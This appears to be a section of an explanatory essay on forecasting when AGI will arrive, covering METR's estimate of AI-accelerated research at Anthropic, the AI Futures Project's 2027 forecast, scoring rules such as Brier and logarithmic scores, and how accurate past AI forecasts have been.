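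METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. It says much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Public data are even more ambiguous. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same pace. The results for unreleased models rule out that interpretation, but outsiders can't test those models.

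The phrase "twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of a temperature scale. If points became easier to gain after October 2025, the index would rise faster without any real acceleration.

### From twice the pace to a forecast for 2027

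Five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as an AI that a company would rather keep than its human researchers, if it had to give up one or the other. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

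They first separated the effect of AI from other causes of the speed-up, and estimated that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Simple arithmetic gives nearly the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which alone would make progress 1.72 times as fast.

They then took the thousands of futures simulated by the AI Futures Model and kept only those in which AI had this effect in November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027. The date was later when they also required the effect to have been only 1.2 in May 2026. Several simpler extrapolations, based for instance on how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work, gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The forecasters weighed these results and settled on 2027.

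The weakest step is the use of the model. Even its most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's inputs, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 by November. A result this unlikely under the model is evidence against it. Suppose a reader had thought the model was 50% likely to be roughly right, and that a speed-up this large had a 20% chance if the model was wrong. Her confidence in the model should then fall to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.20), or about 17%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler extrapolations don't depend on the full model, but they rely on some of the same figures from Anthropic.

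The forecast also depends on using METR's central estimate. At the low end of the range that wouldn't surprise METR, progress is 1.3 times as fast as before, and counting only AI's share of the increase gives a speed-up of 1.24. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected this year, according to Mowshowitz. At the high end, progress is three times as fast, and the speed-up from AI is 2.6. The evidence is therefore compatible both with what Greenblatt expected and with a much larger speed-up.

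Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling in the overall pace of progress would be remarkable if it is real. If algorithms and training compute used to contribute equally, and compute keeps its old pace, algorithms must improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if that matters as much as their labour, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes nine times the labour. Cotra estimates, after allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, that AI multiplies researchers' work by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

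Cotra works backwards from the pace of progress. Kwa (2026) starts from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce per day, which is about eight times what it was in 2021–2024, and infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR dispute the assumptions. "More than double" and "about ten" are compatible, but they leave a wide range for a number that the 2027 forecast depends on.

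### Measurement and judgement

None of the chains of reasoning from data to a date consists entirely of measurements.

| Step | Basis | Effect of a plausible change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting time horizon | measured, with wide error bars | about 15 months across the interval for Opus 4.6 |
| Future doubling time | judgement, based on measured past growth | over two years between 4 and 7 months |
| Required horizon | judgement | 6 to 11 months between one year and three |
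| Whether doublings speed up | judgement | Automated Coder in 2028 or 2049 |
| Recent progress at Anthropic | measured, mostly on unpublished evidence | 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace |
| AI's share of the speed-up | judgement | at 50% instead of 80%, AI's effect falls from 1.7 to 1.45 |
| What the model leaves out | judgement | Lifland moved his 2025 median from late 2030 to mid-2032 |

Lifland made the last adjustment because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes and thought a shortage of training data might slow progress. This adjustment is as large as the effect of many of the inputs, so a date that a headline attributes to "the model" may reflect the forecaster's opinion of the model.

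### Benchmark tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers and businesspeople share METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace many office workers. The tasks behind the chart are easier to grade than most office work because each has a clear goal that a program can check. They also require no knowledge of the project or of colleagues. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. It also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

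The November 2026 results show the same weakness in newer models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its daily work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

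A gap between tests and real work doesn't have to delay AGI by much. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons there can be much longer or shorter. If the horizon for real work is a tenth of the measured one and doubles just as fast, it reaches any given length about 3.3 doublings (log₂10) later. That is a delay of 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower.

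A more serious possibility is that the gap between AI's performance on software tasks and on judgement-heavy tasks is growing. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so AI may be improving more slowly at choosing research directions than at programming. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability have improved faster since 2024, but warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Measuring performance on judgement-heavy tasks over a long period would help settle this, but METR has only begun to collect that data. Until more is available, extrapolations from software tasks are better evidence about when programming will be automated than about when AGI will arrive.

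### Who can check the models

METR publishes the raw results and analysis code behind its time horizon, so outsiders such as Fithian could test whether a different curve fits better. Anyone can also enter new assumptions in the AI Futures Project's online model, but rerunning a model's equations doesn't show that they are the right ones.

Kwa's simpler model leaves out the time horizon and research taste and still arrives at the early 2030s, which is some reassurance. But it isn't independent confirmation, because Kwa took the inputs from other timeline models and from asking around. Kwa calls these inputs educated guesses, and also doubts that anyone can test the model on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025.

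Sarma and colleagues recommend that institutions with no stake in the outcome check influential models as rigorously as climate or economic models are checked. Outsiders could not fully check METR's assessment of Anthropic this way, because the company controls the unpublished evidence. METR took no payment for the work. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it disagreed with the company, judging it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. These are reasons to trust METR's good faith, but a second team with the same access could still interpret the evidence differently.

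Surveys, panels, markets and models each have their own weaknesses:

| Method | Input | Incentive for accuracy | What others can reproduce | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | one-off answers from many researchers | none, since everyone gets the same fee | the averaging, from published answers | the wording moves the date by decades |
| Forecasting panel | repeated answers, with reasons | prizes, mostly for questions that resolve soon | the averaging, and some of the reasoning | forecasters misread a question or predict the panel's verdict instead of the event |
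| Prediction market or forecasting site | bets or forecasts that people can revise at any time | money or points, which are weak rewards for distant dates | the price or median, but not the reasons behind it | few traders, or criteria that fit AGI poorly |
| Published model | measured trends and chosen assumptions | mainly the forecaster's reputation | the calculation, but not the guesses or any secret data | a trend breaks, or one guessed input decides the date |

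## How accurate past AI forecasts have been

People who estimate when AGI will arrive also predict things that happen sooner, such as AI test scores and company revenue, and dozens of those outcomes are now known. Most of the recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do were too low. Forecasts of its wider effects have a mixed record.

### Scoring rules and calibration

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Lower is better on both. If an event happens, a 20% forecast gets a Brier score of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and a logarithmic score of −ln 0.2 = 1.61. If it doesn't happen, the scores are 0.04 and 0.22. Always answering 50% scores 0.25 and 0.69, which is a useful baseline. On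 some published scales, higher is better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports results on the Brier Index, where perfect foresight scores 100% and always answering 50% scores 50%.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. Her expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the score is lowest, which is best, when p = q.

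The Brier and logarithmic scores differ in how they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it a 0.1% chance instead of 1% gets a Brier score of 0.998 instead of 0.98, but a logarithmic score of 6.9 instead of 4.6.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so measuring it takes many forecasts. If an event happens after a 20% forecast, that doesn't show that the forecaster is badly calibrated, because one in five such events should happen. Forecasts also need to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

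To score a whole distribution over dates, one can take the Brier score of the cumulative probability F(t) for each year and add up the results. This is the ranked probability score. The logarithmic score uses only the probability given to the year in which the event happened. Suppose three people forecast a milestone that AI then reaches in 2023:

| Forecast | F(2021) | F(2022) | F(2023) | F(2024) | F(2025) | Ranked score | Logarithmic score |
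|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over several years | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 0.45 | 1.61 |
| Certain of 2024 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 1 | infinite |
| Certain of 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2 | infinite |

Unlike the logarithmic score, the ranked score gives credit for a forecast that is close to the right year. Someone who names a single year with certainty takes a large risk under either rule.

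### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

Most early predictions of AGI named a single year, or something close to it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to one year. He used the midpoint if the predictor gave a range, the year by which the predictor thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving if one was given, and the median expert's answer if the prediction came from a group. If a prediction dated only partial AI or superintelligence, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

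Of the 62 predictions labelled as expert, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years in the future. So did 13 of the 33 labelled as non-expert (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed had a similar spread. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting dates. They also tested the joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

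The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to rest on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public dataset has no column for expertise. The column with 62 entries recorded whether a prediction appealed to "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or an argument. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and four others therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

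| Group | AI 10 to 25 years away | AI more than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. People who work on AGI were the most optimistic, as one would expect if optimists choose that work. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guessed that using forecasts from such people moves the median date about two decades earlier, and that relying on voluntary public statements instead of surveys moves it by less than a decade.

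A survey from the 1970s supports the suspicion about public statements. The computer scientist Donald Michie asked his colleagues when human-level AI would arrive, and most correctly thought it would not be by 2014. The dataset counted all of them as a single prediction, although they outnumbered the known public predictors of the time by about ten to one.

The similarity between failed and recent predictions is also weak evidence. A prediction could have failed by 2012 only if it named a date before then, so the failed group consists of short-range forecasts and old ones. And someone who said in 2010 that AI was 20 years away was predicting 2030, which is the current median on Metaculus.

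### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022, allows a better test. Its experts and superforecasters gave probabilities in advance, with rewards for accuracy. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to what AI went on to achieve:

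| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (academic and professional subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If we treat each group's Olympiad figure as one forecast, the experts' Brier score is 0.84 and the superforecasters' is 0.95, so the two groups look about equally wrong. Their logarithmic scores, 2.45 and 3.77, are further apart because the superforecasters gave the event only about a quarter of the probability the experts did.

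Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Unlike the AI experts, who underestimated progress, the climate experts overestimated it. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. In both fields the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. We therefore can't tell from the AI results alone whether the AI experts did better because they knew more or because they were hopeful about their own subject.

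Two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, also did at least as well as the individual forecasters. Many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but there was no evidence that it was more accurate than extending the trend.

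### Researchers' dates for particular tasks

AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers also include forecasts whose dates have passed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey with what AI had done about six years later, and judged the experts "just right" overall. An overall judgment like this can hide large errors that cancel each other out.

Forecasters made a large error about mathematics, and no error in the opposite direction offset it. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for top journals. In the December 2024 round, the median forecast for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026, about 28 years earlier, and Todd notes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

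To score this forecast, we need the probability that the researchers gave to such an early date, which their median alone doesn't tell us. If their combined curve had the simplest shape, where the chance that the problem remains unsolved halves every 30 years, they gave about a 4% chance to a solution within 21 months, which would score 3.2 on the logarithmic rule.

LEAP asked its experts a less demanding version of the question. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. That forecast scores 0.16 and 0.51, comfortably better than answering 50%. The event came 14 years before the deadline, and people whose dates were much too late can still score well on a yes-or-no question with a distant deadline. Todd, who is on the same panel, gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027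 and so scores 0.86 and 2.66.

Todd had expected a wider gap between new insights and hard problems with known answers. Armstrong and Sotala warned in 2012 that the timing of insights is far harder to predict than that of steady work, and gave famous mathematical problems as their example. If AGI needs an idea nobody has had yet, the wait could be much longer than the trends suggest, or the idea could come next year.

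Written forecasts matter because people misremember what they used to think. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have called an AI solution to a Millennium problem a reason to panic. He complains that people now say nobody ever denied it would happen. The survey shows that less than two years before it happened, many researchers doubted it would happen soon.

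### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly followers of its newsletter and social media posts, what AI would achieve by the end of the year. Many were early in careers in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
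| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

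The forecasts of test scores were good overall, but the near-perfect figure for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered after it.

The revenue forecast was the least accurate. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But this doesn't fully explain the error, because many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have taken it from $6.4 billion to at most $19.2 billion, and it actually grew 4.8-fold.

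Respondents also estimated whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models are. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The forecasts' average Brier score is 0.26 and their average logarithmic score is 0.72, both slightly worse than answering 50% to every question, though three questions is a very small sample.

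Some respondents also gave 80% intervals, ranges that should contain the true value four times in five. Across the seven questions in the table, about 77% of the intervals did, which looks like good calibration. But the share was 87% for software fixing and only 58% for revenue, where the result surprised a large part of the group at once.

### Forecasts for 2026

Todd's comparison, published in October 2026, covers about the following 18 months and several kinds of forecaster. The first two forecasts below are Todd's own, from August 2025. Both were higher than most of the panel's, so most other panellists were further off. The time-horizon medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute.

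| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's yearly revenue rate at the end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
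| Largest AI company's yearly revenue rate in September 2026 | *AI 2027* $38 billion | about $65 billion |

When LEAP's Wave 8 opened, the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. Panellists expected it to roughly double in eight months, but it doubled before the survey closed.

Medians also hide the forecasters who expected more progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030, though the group's median forecast was low.

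In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The scenario *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts, even though it described its authors' most likely course of events and not their median forecast. Its authors graded it in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and found that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as it had predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario places 20 months after its publication would happen after 22 to 29 months.

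The ranking is informal and covers a period of fast progress, so the forecasters who expected the most progress will look the most accurate, even if their reasons were poor. They would have ranked last if progress had slowed.

### One cause behind many errors

These misses are related, because a more capable model tends to do better at mathematics, programming and long tasks all at once, and to sell better. Todd explains that early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Anyone who expected slower progress than the new trend was therefore wrong about FrontierMath, programming and the time horizon together.

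Statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If n forecast errors have the same spread and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as informative as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With ten questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A thousand such questions would still be worth less than two. Nobody has measured the real correlation for these forecasts, but Epoch AI reports that scores on its five tests move together closely, so the whole run of misses may amount to a handful of independent tests.

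Todd also made the mistake, which others could easily make, of expecting scores to rise by a constant number of points. At low scores, progress tends to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a score of 10% to rise only to 12% will tend to forecast too low on each new test.

Earlier forecasts also underestimated some AI progress. In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated test scores but overestimated computing power, publication counts and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. If they had simply been pessimistic about AI, their forecasts would probably have been too low on every measure.

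### Economic effects

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so the leading AI companies' revenue can grow fivefold and still be small compared with GDP.

AI adoption at work has been somewhat faster than expected. Most panellists predicted that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. This error is much smaller than those in the forecasts about programming or mathematics.

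These results are weaker evidence for long timelines than they may seem. The simplest rule in the 2022 tournament would have predicted no large change in GDP. Todd predicted the same while arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. If people with early and late dates make the same forecast, we can't use its success to decide which of them to believe.

### From short-range accuracy to AGI dates

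Accuracy on early questions in the 2022 tournament didn't show whose long-range views to trust, although FRI had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion hadn't brought the two sides together either, despite rewards for persuasive arguments.

Those results concern risks, but Epoch AI looked at timelines directly by comparing survey respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the five tests of ability, the early group's accuracy scores averaged −0.014 and the late group's averaged 0.059. Higher scores were better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If there were no real difference between the groups, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time. People with early dates tended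 to predict higher test scores, but they were neither more nor less accurate overall.

We can't infer much from this comparison about people who expect HLMI in 2080. Nine in ten respondents expected it by 2040, so most of the "late" group expected it in the 2030s.

Forecasters can predict AI test scores accurately and still be wrong about when AGI will arrive, because predicting a high score doesn't establish how close that score is to AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who argues that AGI is decades away. They differ largely over how much test scores indicate about progress towards AGI, so both could predict next year's scores perfectly and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

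We also can't correct an AGI date by the size of past errors. In August 2025 Todd expected a level of performance on FrontierMath to take over four years, and AI reached it in thirteen months, about four times as fast. LEAP's median date for AGI, after allowing for the chance that it never comes, was about 2057, a wait of 31 years. Dividing that wait by four gives early 2034. But forecasts of GDP needed no correction, and applying their record leaves the date at 2057. Choosing between the two dates means deciding whether AGI's arrival will be more like a rising test score or a change in the economy, and people with early and late dates already disagree about that.

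Past errors should still change some people's minds. A forecaster who put AGI in 2060 because she thought AI would need until 2050 to do original mathematics has lost her reason for that date, but she has much less reason to change it if she chose it because she thinks AI will be slow to learn on the job. Similarly, someone who expected AGI in 2027 because *AI 2027* seemed right about the pace of progress should allow for progress at 70% to 90% of that pace.

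### Knowing AI and knowing how to forecast

Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack general forecasting skill. Superforecasters have shown that skill but may lack expertise in AI. According to Murphy and colleagues, most of them earned the title by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, and others did very well on a public site for geopolitical questions. Assuming that things will stay roughly as they are often works in world politics, and that habit may explain why superforecasters gave AI so little chance of an Olympiad gold.

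Subject knowledge wasn't enough for accurate forecasts either. AI researchers predicted that a famous mathematical problem would take 30 years to solve, but it was solved in less than two. Armstrong and Sotala cite research that lists quick feedback among the most important conditions for good expert judgment. Researchers find out within weeks whether a new training method works, but they get no such feedback on their predicted dates for AGI.

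Some people have both kinds of skill. Ajeya Cotra, who built the biological anchors model, came third out of 421 people in the AI Digest survey, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster, came 14th. Superforecasters also seem to be learning. In 2022 they gave AI progress less than half the probability that experts did, but by spring 2026 their forecast for when AI would complete eight-hour tasks was two years earlier than that of LEAP's experts.

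The 2022 tournament's one question on AGI itself is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the superforecasters' logarithmic score will be 4.6 and the experts' 2.4, which is clearly better because lower scores are better. If he hasn't, the scores will be 0.01 and 0.09, a difference too small to distinguish the two groups much.

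## Testing a forecast before its date has passed

Most forecasts of AGI won't resolve for years, and governments and companies will have to act on them before then. Readers can still check whether a forecaster's probabilities are consistent with each other and whether the forecaster changes them for good reasons. They can also ask what the forecast implies about the coming year, and whether investors behave as if they believed it.

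### Coherence

The chance that AGI arrives by 2035 can't be smaller than the chance that it arrives by 2030, because arrival by 2030 is also arrival by 2035. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% for 2030 and 30% for 2035. She should be willing to pay $40 for a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2030, and to sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if it arrives by 2035. After both trades she is down $10. She can't win it back, because if the 2030 ticket pays her $100, she owes $100 on the 2035 ticket. If AGI arrives between the two dates, she loses another $100.

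A stricter definition can't be more likely than a looser one to be met by a given date. In August 2026, a commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog noticed a possible inconsistency with this rule. Daniel Kokotajlo's median arrival date was December 2028 for a Superhuman AI Researcher but November 2028 for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. The latter is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which should include AI research, so it shouldn't arrive first. The one-month inconsistency is small, and "virtually all" leaves some room for AI research to be an exception.

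A coherence check can rule a forecast out, but it can't show that the forecast is accurate. For example, a forecaster could coherently give AGI either a 1% or a 60% chance of arriving in each coming year, if it hasn't arrived before then.

### How a rational forecaster's beliefs move

If a forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 but expects next year's news to raise her estimate to 40% on average, she should say 40% now. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each.

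Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turn this into a test. They measure movement by squaring each change in the probability p and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For a rational forecaster,

expected movement = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The proof takes one line of algebra. If she moves from p to q, then

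(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. The right side averages zero because she already knows p and the average of q is p. So someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be becoming more certain.

A forecaster who goes from 20% to 40%, then to 25%, then to 50% has a total movement of 0.2² + 0.15² + 0.25² = 0.125. Her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), rose from 0.16 to 0.25, so her uncertainty reduction is −0.09.

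A perfectly rational forecaster could easily follow the same path, even though it looks bad. Suppose the first piece of news will move her from 20% to either 40% or 0%, with equal chances. From 40%, the next will move her to 25% four times in five and to 100% otherwise. From 25%, the last will move her to 50% or 0%, again with equal chances. At every step, the average of her possible next probabilities, weighted by their chances, equals her current probability.

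| Path | Chance of this path | Movement | Fall in p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 0% | 50% | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 20%, 40%, 100% | 10% | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| 20%, 40%, 25%, 0% | 20% | 0.125 | 0.16 |
| 20%, 40%, 25%, 50% | 20% | 0.125 | −0.09 |
| Weighted average | | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The suspicious path comes up one time in five, so only a great deal of movement on a single question would be strong evidence that a forecaster is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability. They prove that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07 before the question resolves, and they believe the true limit is nearer 1.31. Reaching 1.31 would take 33 swings of 20 percentage points each. Very little movement on one question doesn't show that a forecaster is irrational, because some kinds of news change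 a rational person's beliefs only in tiny steps.

The test works better on many questions together. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, which suggests a stable habit. Excess movement can come from overreacting to news or from forgetting what one knew before it. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal.

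### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Few forecasters have published as many changes of mind about AGI as Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project. Several newspapers overstated how far the forecasters had pushed back their dates, because they compared the most likely year for AGI in Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), which was 2027, with the forecasters' later medians. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this error and lists the medians. The table combines that list with later updates. "AGI" here means Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and an Automated Coder can do all of a company's coding.

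| Date of forecast | AGI, Kokotajlo | AGI, Lifland | Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder, Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | | |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | | |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | | |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | | | November 2027 | January 2030 |

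Kokotajlo's AGI date moved later by more than two years and then came most of the way back. Comparing his first entry for AGI with his last for an Automated Coder would wrongly suggest that his date had barely changed. The group's November 2026 forecast for 2027 concerns another milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

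The group also changed the conditions for its forecasts. Until August 2026, it had not settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the dates now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown would give an earlier date under the new rule, even without learning anything new about AI.

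The movement test doesn't apply to these dates. It works for probabilities because they must stay between 0% and 100%, whereas a date can move by centuries. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be likely for some rational forecaster. Medians are even less constrained, because a rational forecaster's current median doesn't have to equal the expected value of her future medians.

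The direction of a forecaster's revisions can still suggest that they are reacting too slowly to news. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median for AGI moved earlier five times, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. After three or four of these moves, he might have asked whether he was underreacting. In 2021 he had deliberately discounted the views of people in AI because he thought they were biased towards early dates. This was sensible, but if he discounted them too heavily, each year's news would have pushed him the same way. From mid-2025 his date moved later, partly because of corrections to the group's model, and in 2026 it moved earlier again. Such reversals are a good sign, because they make it harder to predict the direction of his next revision from the last one.

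A probability for a fixed date is easier to assess. The reader who noticed the slip in August also reported that Kokotajlo's probability of Top-Expert-Dominating AI by the end of 2027 had gone from 25% to 23%. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo's odds had risen 1.8-fold since August if he was at the bottom of that range, and about sixfold if he was at the top. The new evidence, mainly METR's report on Anthropic, would need a likelihood ratio of that size to justify the change. A rise to 65% wouldn't show that he was irrational in August, since a rational forecaster at 23% has up to a 35% chance (23/65) of reaching 65% at some point.

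In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the change reasonable but late. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI were already telling the public about their pace, so if people expected a report from inside Anthropic to show acceleration, they should have included it in their forecasts months earlier. The forecasters had not expected so much acceleration, so this is a criticism of their August forecasts. Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

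### The forecast that is always three years away

A forecaster who says every January that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within three years may be coherent, even if she looks foolish after ten years without it. If the chance of arrival is the same every year, her forecast implies a yearly chance of 1 − 2^(−1/3), or about 21%. The chance of no AGI after t years is then 2^(−t/3), which is 25% after six years and about 10% after ten.

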